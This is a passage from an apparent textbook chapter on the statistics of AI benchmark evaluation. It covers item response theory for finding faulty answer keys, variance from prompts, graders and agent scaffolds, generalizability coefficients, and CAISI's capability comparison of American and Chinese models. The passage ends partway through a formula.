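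Difficulty alone cannot distinguish a flawed question from a sound but very hard one. Suppose 22 models each attempt two questions once, and six models get each question right. The six are mostly the strongest models if the question is sound, but they may be the weakest if its answer key is wrong. The 1PL form gives both questions the same difficulty because it uses only the number of right answers. An evaluator who finds an extreme estimate should therefore check which models succeeded.

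Land and Bikel (2026) built a test on this pattern in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*. They used answers from 114 models to fit two curves to each item. In one, the chance of matching the answer key approaches 100% as models get stronger, and in the other it approaches zero. They flagged the item if the second curve fitted better.

They also ranked items by how many models disagreed with the answer key, which gives the same order as 1PL difficulty when every model attempts every item once. Of the 100 most suspicious items in that ranking, 80% had a wrong answer in the key, compared with 98% when using the two curves. GPT-5.4 judged which answers were wrong because checking about 20,000 items by hand was impractical.

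Difficulty is thus a useful but cruder signal, and these percentages would be lower on a benchmark with fewer errors. Kordi and colleagues reviewed samples from the hardest tenth of each of their benchmarks and found no systematic mislabelling. On GSM8K, fewer than 4% of those questions had a wrong answer key. Most hard questions have correct answer keys, and wrong keys are common only among the very hardest.

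On GPQA-Diamond, Land and Bikel flagged 6 of the 165 questions they analysed. They did not confirm that any were faulty, because judging them requires specialist knowledge. Strong models can also agree on a tempting wrong answer, which produces the same pattern as a faulty answer key. The flags, like NIST's difficulty estimates, therefore identify questions for experts to review.

NIST's 22 models would be a small panel for this purpose. In Land and Bikel's tests, 98% of the top 100 flags were genuine errors with the full panel, 90% with 29 models and 85% with 15. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80 models from at least ten organisations, because models from the same developer tend to make the same mistakes.

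### Two tasks with the same average score

NIST's clearest example of variance decomposition comes from BIG-Bench Hard. A set of the tested models averaged about 83% on both "Penguins in a Table" and "Formal Fallacies". Their answers to individual questions were more consistent in the Penguins task, but their performance varied more from one question to another.

If a model had an 83% chance of answering each question correctly, all its variance, 0.83 × 0.17 = 0.141, would be within questions, whereas if it always answered the same 83% of questions correctly, all of it would be between questions. Both tasks fall between these extremes, and Formal Fallacies is closer to the first than the Penguins task is.

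The difference matters to someone using the model. If every item has an 83% chance of success, the user can ask each question five times and take the most common answer, which raises accuracy to about 96% on questions with two possible answers. If the model always fails the same items, asking again doesn't help, and the user needs a better model or a way to recognise the questions it can't answer.

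Repeated trials are also more useful on a task like Formal Fallacies. With 250 questions, going from one trial per question to ten would narrow the 95% interval for generalized accuracy from ±4.7 points to ±1.5 if all the variance were within questions, but would leave it unchanged if all the variance were between them.

Inconsistent answers can come from guessing as well as from unstable reasoning. Formal Fallacies has only two possible answers, so guessing could explain part of the gap between the tasks. Suppose a model always answers 66% of the questions correctly and picks an answer at random on the other 34%. Its accuracy is 83%, and 60% of the variance is within questions, all of it from guessing. An evaluator could test this explanation by adding a guessing parameter to the GLMM.

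NIST applied the same decomposition to Global-MMLU Lite and reports that it shows differences between languages. This can provide information that average scores don't. For example, a model might score 80% in both Swahili and French but change its answers more often in Swahili. A Swahili-speaking user would then have more reason to ask a question more than once. If the model always failed the same Swahili questions, a reviewer should check the translations of those questions.

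### How far the results extend

Whether 22 models are enough depends on what the evaluator wants to estimate. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated item difficulties for 25 benchmarks, including GPQA-Diamond. For most of the benchmarks they used 12 models, with up to 32 trials per item. The results changed little when they left out one model at a time, so they judged 12 sufficient.

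But they deliberately chose models of widely different abilities, from 1.7 billion to 397 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). NIST tested only frontier models, which tend to solve the same easy items. Suppose 22 equally capable models each answer an item once, and the item spread is 2. The standard error of the item's estimated difficulty is about 0.4 in log-odds if the models solve it half the time, and about 1.2 if they solve it 98% of the time. NIST could therefore distinguish a hard item from a very hard one better than it could rank the easy ones.

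Kordi and colleagues found that the order of difficulty was almost identical when they used only a quarter of their models. But that quarter still included more than 1,000 models, so the finding offers less support than it might seem to for a study of 22 models like NIST's.

The 22 models also come from one period. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) called GPQA "clearly saturated" in May, three months after NIST published its report. A model that scores 96% on GPQA-Diamond misses about eight questions, so repeating the experiment with today's leading models would mean estimating difficulty from very few failures. The extra difficulty of chemistry may have shrunk or disappeared. The broad order of difficulty may last longer, since Kordi and colleagues found that two newer models not used to estimate difficulty also did worse on the questions rated harder.

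All three benchmarks consist of questions with short answers that a computer can mark. Many newer evaluations test agents, which use tools to carry out a task in many steps. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data*, another chapter of the textbook on measuring AI, warns that standard item response models may not suit such tasks because they assume that an item's difficulty is fixed. If an agent deletes the wrong file in its second step, the rest of the task becomes harder, but the agent might not make that mistake on another attempt at the same item.

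## Errors that come from prompts, graders and agent software

A benchmark score also depends on choices that most evaluators make once and keep fixed. One is the *prompt*, the wording that presents a question to the model. Another is the *grader*, which marks the answers. Many evaluators use a second language model to grade answers that can't be checked against a simple key, and some graders are stricter than others. For a model that works as an agent, a third choice is the *scaffold* (or harness), the software that gives the model tools and runs it in a loop until the task is finished.

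The confidence intervals described so far account for the choice of items and the random variation in a model's answers. If an evaluator uses the same prompt, grader and scaffold throughout, they affect every score in the same way, so their effect doesn't show up in the spread of the scores. Adding items then narrows the interval around a figure that another evaluator might not reproduce with different software.

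A scaffold can hide the differences between models. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, examined ComtradeBench, where an agent has to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. The standard scaffold retried failed requests, removed duplicate records and submitted the results. With this scaffold, Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5 out of 100, but a script with no language model scored 96.8. The original grader also gave invented records the same mark as correct ones. When the models had to do the work themselves and a new grader compared their records with the true ones, the scores of eight models ranged from 0 to 0.974 out of 1.

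### Adding each source to the mixed model

The basic GLMM contains an effect for each model and each item, and evaluators can add a model-by-item effect. To include scaffolds, they add two more random effects:

log(*p* ÷ (1 − *p*)) = θⱼ + *b*ᵢ + *c*ᵢⱼ + *u*ₛ + *v*ⱼₛ

Here *u*ₛ is the effect of scaffold *s* on all models, and *v*ⱼₛ is its additional effect on model *j*. Each has its own variance. If all the models use the same scaffold, a large *u*ₛ raises their scores without changing the ranking, but *v*ⱼₛ can change the ranking because the scaffold may help some models more than others.

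Prompts and graders get the same kinds of terms. For graders, the evaluator can also add a grader-by-item effect, because two graders may be equally strict on average but disagree about particular answers.

An evaluator has to vary a source of error to estimate its variance. Testing with one scaffold provides no information about the variance between scaffolds, just as running one trial per question provides none about the within-question variance *W*.

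### The generalizability coefficient

Educational testers face a similar problem when a student's mark depends on the examiner as well as the student. Their method, generalizability theory, summarises the estimated variances in a *generalizability coefficient*:

coefficient = variance of real differences ÷ (variance of real differences + error variance)

The coefficient is 1 if the observed differences between models are all real and 0 if they are all error. For a ranking, the error variance includes only effects that can change the order of the models. The analyst treats the models as random too, because the formula needs a variance for the differences between them.

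Suppose the models' accuracies, averaged over all suitable scaffolds, have a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. The model-by-scaffold effects also have a standard deviation of 4 points, so both variances are 16. As in the earlier paired comparison, the variance is 0.04 for model-by-item effects and 0.06 for luck, or 400 and 600 in squared percentage points. If each model attempts *n* items once with each of *S* scaffolds, then

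error variance = 16 ÷ *S* + 400 ÷ *n* + 600 ÷ (*nS*)

With 200 items and one scaffold, the error variance is 16 + 2 + 3 = 21, and the coefficient is 16 ÷ (16 + 21) = 0.43. Other designs give:

| Items | Scaffolds | Trials per model | Error variance | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1 | 200 | 21 | 0.43 |
| 400 | 1 | 400 | 18.5 | 0.46 |
| Unlimited | 1 | Unlimited | 16 | 0.50 |
| 50 | 4 | 200 | 15 | 0.52 |
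| 200 | 2 | 400 | 11.5 | 0.58 |

Doubling the number of items barely helps, because most of the error comes from the scaffold. Using the extra 200 trials to test a second scaffold helps much more. Even 50 items with four scaffolds give a steadier ranking than unlimited items with one scaffold.

The best choice depends on the variances. If the model-by-scaffold effects had a standard deviation of only 1 point, 400 items with one scaffold would give a coefficient of 0.82, and 200 items with two scaffolds would give 0.80. Adding items would then be slightly better, and simpler. Analysts call this kind of projection a *decision study*, or D-study.

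The coefficient also depends on which models the evaluator compares. If their real accuracies had a standard deviation of 2 points instead of 4, the coefficient in the first row would fall from 0.43 to 0.16, even though the benchmark would be just as precise.

### How much graders and prompts matter

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used a mixed model with terms for items, prompts, temperatures and graders. In one test on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, three language models graded 141 answers as safe or unsafe, using five versions of the grading prompt and repeating each judgment.

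Differences in how strict the graders were overall accounted for 43.8% of the variance of the average score. Disagreements between graders about particular answers added 16.7%, and differences in how graders reacted to the prompt wording added 12.4%. Differences between items accounted for 20.8%, and the prompt's overall effect accounted for less than 0.5%. The graders rated 94% of the answers safe, so most of the variation came from a few borderline cases.

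The simple average method leaves out most of this variance. Its standard error was 53–70% smaller than Messing's corrected one in the safety test and in another test on political ideology, so the corrected intervals were roughly two to three times as wide.

When results depend on one grader and one prompt, a larger sample can make confidence intervals less reliable. Messing had language models judge 4,676 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two answers. The target was the average verdict of three graders using five prompts. Ordinary 95% intervals based on one grader and one prompt did reasonably well with 100 pairs, but with 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time, because the extra pairs narrowed the interval around that grader's own average.

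A faulty prompt can distort results even when a benchmark has an answer key, as MMLU does. On MMLU, items accounted for about 80% of the variance and prompts for only 2.7%. Accuracy ranged from 83.9% to 85.3% across four prompts. A fifth prompt didn't tell the models to answer with a letter, and many responses were cut off before they reached an answer. Marking those responses wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance to 70%. Evaluators should fix such a fault rather than treat it as ordinary variation between prompts.

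Messing's remedy is a small pilot study that crosses the prompts and graders an evaluator might use. The evaluator estimates the variances from the pilot, then uses a D-study to plan the full evaluation. For AILuminate, going from one prompt and one grader to three of each would nearly halve the standard error, at nine times the cost. Using five prompts, three graders and eight repetitions would cost 120 times as much as the original design and reduce the error by only another 5%. Using fewer items and more graders would reduce the standard error by 9% at no extra cost.

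Three graders are too few to estimate precisely how much graders in general differ. If their average scores followed a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the standard deviation would run from about half to about six times the estimate. The Chatbot Arena test can't show how much graders in general differ, because its target was the average of the same three graders. But the finding that graders matter did not depend on any one of them. The three grader-related sources together made up 73% of the variance on AILuminate, and between 68% and 83% when Messing left out one grader at a time.

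Other studies also find that the choice of grader matters more than the wording of its prompt, but the size of the difference depends on the task. In *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026), the grader explained 8.7% of the variance in scores and the prompting strategy 1.2%. The grader's share was 44% for summaries and below 1% for translations. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten models mark 600 question-and-answer pairs as right or wrong. The graders were correct 96.5% of the time on average, so an evaluation with clear right answers may need only one good grader.

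Repeating the grading with the same graders is a poor substitute for trying different ones. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026) collected three sets of answers from each model and had the same panel of three graders mark each set three times. The models' scores varied 1.6 to 3.1 times as much between sets of answers as between gradings of the same set. The paper therefore recommends prioritizing more answers over repeated grading. This helps reduce random variation, but it doesn't correct for a grader who is consistently too lenient.

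### Why more tasks may not steady an agent ranking

For agents, the scaffold is often the source that evaluators most need to vary. In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) calculated generalizability coefficients for real rankings. Their main data came from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, which a research group at Princeton runs, and covered 29,923 attempts at tasks from nine benchmarks, with 54 models and 13 scaffolds. The same model at two levels of reasoning effort counts as two models. The benchmarks cover web browsing, programming, scientific work and customer service.

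Hardy and colleagues fitted a Bayesian GLMM to all nine benchmarks together. Squaring its standard deviations gives each source's share of the variance:

| Source of variation | Standard deviation (log-odds) | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 2.45 | 31% |
| Task | 2.41 | 30% |
| Luck and other unexplained variation | 1.81 | 17% |
| Task by scaffold | 1.03 | 5% |
| Task by model | 0.88 | 4% |
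| Scaffold | 0.79 | 3% |
| Model | 0.78 | 3% |
| Benchmark by scaffold | 0.69 | 2% |
| Benchmark by model by scaffold | 0.55 | 2% |
| Benchmark by model | 0.52 | 1% |
| Model by scaffold | 0.36 | 1% |

The two largest sources of variation in scores are differences in difficulty between benchmarks and between tasks. These don't change the ranking if all models attempt the same tasks, so the models' small share of the variation is less of a problem than it seems. Effects that depend on both the model and something else can change the ranking.

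A separate fit to each benchmark gave the following coefficients:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Scaffolds | Ranking models, current tasks | Ranking models, unlimited tasks | Ranking model–scaffold pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORE-Bench Hard | 45 | 3 | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| SciCode | 65 | 3 | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.98 |
| ScienceAgentBench | 102 | 2 | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| τ-bench Airline | 50 | 3 | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.94 |
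| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 | 2 | 0.54 | 0.55 | 0.99 |
| USACO | 307 | 2 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.99 |
| GAIA | 165 | 2 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.99 |
| AssistantBench | 33 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.94 |
| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 2 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.97 |

Adding unlimited tasks would raise the coefficient for ranking models by less than 0.1 on every benchmark. USACO and Online-Mind2Web have the most tasks but rank models poorly, because almost all the remaining error comes from how well each model suits the scaffold. More tasks help when the benchmark is small and a model's strengths vary from task to task, but τ-bench Airline, which would gain the most, would reach a coefficient of only 0.67.

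Covering more benchmarks helps a ranking that is supposed to apply to agent tasks in general. With one benchmark, one scaffold and unlimited tasks, the variances from the combined fit give

0.608 ÷ (0.608 + 0.270 + 0.130 + 0.303) ≈ 0.46

The numbers after the first in the brackets are the benchmark-by-model, model-by-scaffold and three-way variances. Using nine benchmarks divides the benchmark-by-model and three-way variances by nine and raises the coefficient to 0.76. Adding a second scaffold would raise it to 0.84. Hardy and colleagues project a similar rise, from 0.44 to 0.75, from spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one.

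This also makes a cheaper evaluation possible. The full set of runs cost more than $47,000, but running about 14 tasks from each benchmark would cost an estimated $8,144 and give a coefficient of about 0.71.

The estimates for individual benchmarks are much less certain than they appear in the table. Each benchmark had only two or three scaffolds, and 11 of the 13 scaffolds appeared on just one benchmark. USACO had 13 models but only 14 pairings of model and scaffold, so only one model ran with both scaffolds. USACO's coefficient for ranking models must therefore depend heavily on the prior. Hardy and colleagues estimated how closely the rankings from two scaffolds would agree. On Online-Mind2Web the estimate was 0.15, with a 95% interval from almost zero to 0.58.

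Messing found the same problem with more scaffolds, in 22,198 trials of 17 models on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The leaderboard's published intervals, which account only for chance, separated four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. After also accounting for variation between tasks and between the six scaffolds, Messing could not separate any of the pairs. The model-by-scaffold effects had a standard deviation of 3.5 percentage points.

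Scaffolds can have a small average effect on benchmark scores and still cause large changes in how models rank. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports 60,112 evaluations of six models on four safety benchmarks, in which scaffolds explained only 0.5% of the variance in results. Two of the three scaffolds changed the average score by less than 2 points. The third broke each question into parts and often dropped the multiple-choice options, which lowered the average by 7.3 points. On a test of whether models tell users what they want to hear, this third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8.

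### Measuring consistency as well as accuracy

Averaging over prompts, scaffolds and trials gives a better estimate of accuracy, but a user also needs to know how much an agent's results vary. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) argues that evaluators should measure this variation and report it with accuracy. The paper's first version, which Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) also describes, covered 14 models, and the later conference version covers 15.

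They define twelve metrics in four groups. Consistency measures whether an agent gets the same result, takes similar steps and uses similar resources when it repeats a task. Robustness measures how well its accuracy holds up when the wording, data format or tools change. Predictability measures whether its stated confidence matches its results. Safety measures how often it breaks rules and how much harm that causes.

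The metric for consistent results is closely related to the within-question variance *W*. If an agent succeeds in a share *p* of its attempts at a task, its consistency on that task is

(2*p* − 1)² = 1 − 4*p*(1 − *p*)

The average over all tasks is therefore 1 − 4*W*. If a customer-service agent approves the same valid refund request in three attempts out of five, its consistency on that request is (2 × 0.6 − 1)² = 0.04. An agent that always or never approves it has a consistency of 1.

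If an agent always fails the same tasks, its owner can identify those tasks and give them to a person, which isn't possible when the failures are random. Rabanser and colleagues consider random failures most serious when an agent acts without supervision. A programmer can discard a coding assistant's bad suggestion, but an automated refund takes effect at once.

The researchers tested the models on GAIA and on 26 airline tasks from τ-bench, leaving out 24 others with known errors. Each agent attempted every task five times and also received five rewordings of each instruction. Over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose substantially, but overall reliability improved only slightly, and barely at all on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Most agents coped well when the researchers made tools fail at random, but many did worse when an instruction was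 reworded.

One objection to measuring consistency is that a good enough model will also be consistent, which is true near 100% accuracy. An agent with 95% accuracy must have a consistency of at least (2 × 0.95 − 1)² = 0.81, while one with 50% accuracy could have any consistency from 0 to 1. Rabanser and colleagues defend the measure on the ground that it is most informative when comparing agents of similar accuracy. They also accept that consistency isn't always desirable, since a brainstorming tool should produce different ideas each time.

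Five attempts per task make agents look more consistent than they are. An agent with a 50% chance of success on every task has a true consistency of zero, but the formula gives it an average of 0.20 after five attempts, because chance alone produces some lopsided results. The correction for *W* described earlier, multiplying by *k* ÷ (*k* − 1), would remove this bias. The study also used only one scaffold per benchmark, so the models might compare differently with other scaffolds.

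### When one prompt and one scaffold are enough

An evaluator who will deploy one fixed prompt and scaffold does not need to average over others. Suppose a company has already built its customer-service software and wants to choose a model for it. If one model works unusually well with that software, the company will benefit from that advantage whenever it uses the model, so the model-by-scaffold variance is part of the real difference between the models.

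In the worked example, this changes the coefficient for 200 items from 0.43 to

(16 + 16) ÷ (16 + 16 + 5) = 0.86

Doubling the items now raises the coefficient to 0.93, so the company should spend its money on more items. The leaderboard results follow the same pattern, with coefficients of at least 0.94 for ranking model–scaffold pairs on every benchmark. Adding scaffold variance to the company's margin of error would only make the interval too wide. In simulations with a fixed set of graders and prompts, Messing's 95% intervals contained the true value 99–100% of the time.

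Gringras's results also support testing the exact system that someone plans to use. One scaffold moved the scores of Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 in opposite directions, so an average over scaffolds would have been little help to a buyer who planned to use either model with that scaffold.

The argument doesn't extend to everything an evaluator holds fixed. The company controls its own instructions to the model but not how customers phrase their requests, so it still needs to test different wordings. The company also won't deploy the grader. If a lenient grader passes bad answers, customers will receive those answers, so the company should check a sample of the grades against human judgments.

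The tested system also has to match the deployed one. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* tested the same OpenAI model through the ChatGPT website and the API on 401 questions about safety and bias. Accuracy differed by about 2–3 points between the two, and turning on web search lowered it by up to 8 points. A company that tests a model through the API without search would therefore need to test it again before offering it with search turned on.

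## How CAISI uses a related model to compare American and Chinese AI

The US government wants to compare the best American and Chinese models across many kinds of task, and no single benchmark covers them all. CAISI therefore combines results from many benchmarks into one capability score per model, then converts the gap between models' scores into months. In its *Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, CAISI (2026) found that the most capable Chinese model it had tested was about eight months behind the American frontier.

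### One score from many benchmarks

CAISI uses the 1PL form of item response theory, a close relative of the GLMM. It sets the log-odds that a model succeeds at a task equal to the model's capability minus the task's difficulty. The models don't all have to attempt the same tasks, as long as their tasks overlap enough to link them. For example, CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on only some of the 285 security challenges in its CTF-Archive-Diamond benchmark, and used the fitted statistical model to estimate a score of 32% on the full set.

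For the DeepSeek assessment, CAISI gave equal weight to five domains (cybersecurity, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics) and to each benchmark within a domain. In an ordinary fit, every task has the same influence, so a benchmark with 489 tasks would far outweigh one with 30.

CAISI says it chose the 1PL form for its simplicity and "strong predictive performance", but gives no figures for that performance. Neither this assessment nor CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which uses the same form, cites NIST AI 800-3 as its basis.

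The capability scores are in points, on a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. A lead of 400 points means ten times the odds of solving any given task:

ratio of odds = 10^(gap in points ÷ 400)

A lead of 200 points therefore roughly triples the odds.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek V4 Pro is an open-weight model, which means that anyone can download and run it. CAISI tested it in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. The fit covered 16 benchmarks and 35 models, and gave these scores with 95% confidence intervals:

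| Model | Capability score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 1260 ± 28 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 999 ± 27 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 800 ± 28 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 749 ± 46 |

GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 460 points, so its odds of solving a task are 10^1.15, or about 14 times as high. The effect on the chance of success depends on the task:

| DeepSeek V4's chance | GPT-5.5's chance |
|---|---|
| 1% | 12% |
| 10% | 61% |
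| 50% | 93% |
| 90% | 99% |

The 14-fold ratio applies to the odds of solving a single task, and average scores make the gap look smaller. On GPQA-Diamond, DeepSeek V4 scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Those scores are equivalent to odds of 9 to 1 and 24 to 1, a ratio of only 2.7. Both models almost always solve most of those questions, and multiplying the odds by 14 barely changes a chance that is already close to 100%.

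DeepSeek V4 leads GPT-5.4 mini by 51 points, but CAISI calls their scores similar. If the errors in the two scores were unrelated, the margin of error on that lead would be 54 points, so the data don't clearly separate the two models.

The estimate of eight months comes from matching DeepSeek V4 with GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. DeepSeek's own benchmark results suggested a smaller lag. CAISI read them as putting V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old.

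### GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3

Z.ai, a company in Beijing, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, with overall capabilities similar to GPT-5.2, which came out about six months earlier, in December 2025.

CAISI changed the tests between the two assessments, so the drop in its estimate from eight months to six does not necessarily mean the lag shrank. The July fit used 15 benchmarks and, like the earlier one, 35 models. It left out ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning on which DeepSeek V4 had done badly, and added ExploitBench, a security benchmark.

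Z.ai released GLM-5.3 on 14 August, according to NIST. CAISI's 17 September assessment of the model covered its cyber capabilities, as Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) of Anthropic note in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*. It therefore doesn't give a third overall lag to compare with the other two.

### Checking the errors in the GLM-5.2 table

The July assessment lists each model's score on nine benchmarks with an error. Four of the rows, for three of the models, are:

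| Benchmark | Items | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 198 | 91.4 ± 2.0 | 95.5 ± 1.5 | 90.4 ± 2.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 489 | 75.3 ± 2.0 | 81.0 ± 1.8 | 73.6 ± 2.8 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | 30 | 98.6 ± 0.8 | 100.0 ± 0.0 | 97.1 ± 1.2 |
| PUMaC 2024 | 55 | 95.5 ± 1.4 | 96.4 ± 1.3 | 96.4 ± 1.3 |

CAISI doesn't give the formula for these errors, but the published numbers are enough to reconstruct it. The calculations that follow are not CAISI's own. For GLM-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on GPQA-Diamond, the simple average method gives

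√(0.914 × 0.086 ÷ 198) = 0.020 and √(0.955 × 0.045 ÷ 198) = 0.015

These match the table, as do the errors for the other three models in the full row. Every score in the row also corresponds to a whole number of correct answers out of 198, which suggests one trial per question. So the figures after the ± sign are standard errors, while those in the DeepSeek assessment's capability scores are 95% intervals. A reader who misses this difference will think the GLM-5.2 scores are about twice as precise as they are. The 95% interval for GLM-5.2 on GPQA-Diamond is plus or minus 3.9 points.

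GPT-5.5 missed nine questions and GLM-5.2 missed 17. Without pairing, *z* for the difference in generalized accuracy is only 1.6. In a paired comparison, GPT-5.5's lead would be significant if GLM-5.2 also missed at least five of those nine questions. That is quite plausible, but the table doesn't give results by question.

The standard errors for mathematics are harder to justify. On OTIS-AIME 2025, all five models' standard errors are consistent with treating seven attempts at each of the 30 problems as 210 independent results, which Miller warns against. DeepSeek V4's score implies six failures in 210 attempts. If all six were on one problem, the standard error for generalizing to similar problems would be 2.9 points instead of 1.2.

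The simple average method fails when a model gets a perfect score, as with GPT-5.5's "100.0 ± 0.0". The Wilson interval for a score of 30 out of 30 is 88.6% to 100%.

The errors also suggest that some runs were incomplete. DeepSeek V4's error on SWE-bench Verified is about the size expected if only half of the 489 tasks had been run. If the missing tasks were harder or easier than the rest, a capability fit can account for the difference, but a direct comparison of percentages cannot.

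These standard errors don't include the effect of the prompt. CAISI ran the mathematics benchmarks with a custom prompt from Z.ai and reports that scores were 5–10% lower without it. GLM-5.2's published standard errors on the three mathematics benchmarks are between 0.8 and 1.4 points.

### Which benchmarks count, and for how much

The DeepSeek result depends more on the choice of benchmarks than the margin of 28 points suggests. DeepSeek V4 nearly matched GPT-5.5 in mathematics but was far behind in cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, so its overall deficit depends on how much each domain counts.

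A simple calculation with the nine benchmarks in CAISI's May table shows the effect. It averages the published percentages instead of repeating the full 1PL fit, which also used older benchmarks:

| Weighting | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 | GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five domains equally | 83.1% | 70.7% | 63.1% | 20.0 points |
| Four domains equally, without ARC-AGI-2 | 84.1% | 72.7% | 67.3% | 16.8 |
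| Nine benchmarks equally | 86.6% | 76.9% | 72.1% | 14.4 |

If every benchmark counts equally, rather than every domain, the three models stay in the same order, but GPT-5.5's lead over DeepSeek V4 shrinks by more than a quarter. Three of the nine benchmarks test mathematics, where the models score almost the same. ARC-AGI-2 is the only test of abstract reasoning in the table, so when domains count equally, it counts as much as all three mathematics benchmarks together.

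Scores on one such benchmark can also change quickly. In CAISI's table, DeepSeek V4 scored 46% on ARC-AGI-2, against 79% for GPT-5.5. By October, the later DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had reached 78.1%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. The scoring methods differ, so the comparison is approximate, but DeepSeek had clearly closed much of the gap.

In its defence, CAISI says it committed to its overall suite in advance and did not select benchmarks based on results. This rules out dropping tests on which a Chinese model did well, but it doesn't show that the suite was balanced to begin with, and the suite has since changed. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* says that the centre "likely has its own political agenda", though it offers no evidence that politics affected the results. DeepSeek also had an interest in the outcome, and it chose the benchmarks in its own report.

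Another objection is that outsiders can't check all the tests. CAISI built PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. It keeps the PortBench tasks private. The ARC-AGI-2 questions were "semi-private", meaning a few third parties may have seen them. Secrecy protects the tests from contamination, and a public benchmark can't guarantee that protection.

DeepSeek V4 did much worse than GPT-5.5 on both of these tests, but scored close to it on most of the public benchmarks. Contamination of the public benchmarks could explain this, but so could their being easier. The leading models score above 90% on GPQA-Diamond and the mathematics benchmarks, which leaves little room for a gap. DeepSeek V4 was also 39 points behind on CTF-Archive-Diamond, even though CAISI describes that benchmark as public.

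CAISI's set-up may also have put the Chinese models at a disadvantage. For DeepSeek V4, CAISI used the developer's recommended settings and checked for mistakes by reproducing the developer's published GPQA-Diamond result. It also used the same scaffold and token budgets for all models, but Hardy and colleagues found that a shared scaffold can suit some models better than others. CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', which it attributes to differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

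### One dimension of capability

Under the 1PL form, a model with a higher capability has a better chance of solving every task. Opus 4.6 scores 199 points above DeepSeek V4, so it should do better on all nine benchmarks, but in CAISI's table it does better on five. DeepSeek V4 is ahead on FrontierScience, a set of difficult science questions, and on all three mathematics benchmarks, including OTIS-AIME 2025, where it scores 97% to Opus 4.6's 92%.

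Some of these differences are small enough to be due to chance, but the three mathematics results agree, which suggests that the two models have different strengths. Luo and colleagues found a similar pattern among open models on BIG-Bench Hard. A single score averages these strengths together, so a user who wants a model for mathematics would learn more from the separate results.

It also makes the margin of error look small. GPT-5.5 leads DeepSeek V4 by 39 points in cybersecurity, 33 in abstract reasoning, 20.5 in software engineering, 5.5 in science and 2 in mathematics. If these five domains were a random sample of all the domains that matter, the average lead of 20 points would have a 95% margin of error of about 20. They aren't a random sample, and the leads vary partly because the mathematics tests are too easy. But the calculation illustrates how much a claim about "overall" capability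 depends on the domains included, and the margin of plus or minus 28 doesn't appear to reflect that.

CAISI partly addresses the problem by fitting a separate scale for cyber capabilities. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to Opus 4.6, which was released in February 2026, so GLM-5.2 lagged by about four months instead of six.

When CAISI placed another Chinese model, Kimi K3, on the cyber scale in July, it warned that the interval was wider than for other models because the score came from one benchmark with 41 tasks. The wider interval accounts for the small number of tasks, but may not account for the chance that Kimi K3 is unusually good or bad at the one kind of task tested.

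A more basic objection is that capability has no natural unit. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that every measure tracks something related to capability but not identical to it. The essay accepts that Elo-type scores express chances of winning, but only within the contest that produced them. CAISI's points likewise express the odds of solving tasks like those in its suite. They don't establish that a model with 400 more points is ten times as useful, or that going from 800 to 1,000 matters as much in practice as going from 1,000 to 1,200.

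### Converting the gap into months

A lag in months is easier to understand than a gap in points, but it adds another estimate. If the American frontier rises along a straight line, then

lag = gap below the line ÷ points gained per month

If DeepSeek V4 exactly matched GPT-5, the American frontier would have risen 460 points in about eight months, or 58 points a month. At that rate, an error of 28 points in DeepSeek V4's score would change the lag by only half a month. The frontier's slope has a larger effect on the lag. With the same 460-point gap, the lag would be ten months if the frontier rose 45 points a month and six months if it rose 75.

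For GLM-5.2, CAISI fitted straight lines by least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared vertical distances between the line and the points. It used only frontier models, defined as those more capable than any earlier model from the same country. The lines start with OpenAI's o1 because frontier models began to support step-by-step reasoning then.

The shaded region around each line is a 95% *Working–Hotelling band*. An ordinary confidence interval concerns the height of the line on one date, while this band is wide enough to contain the whole line in 95% of repetitions. At date *t*, it extends above and below the fitted line by

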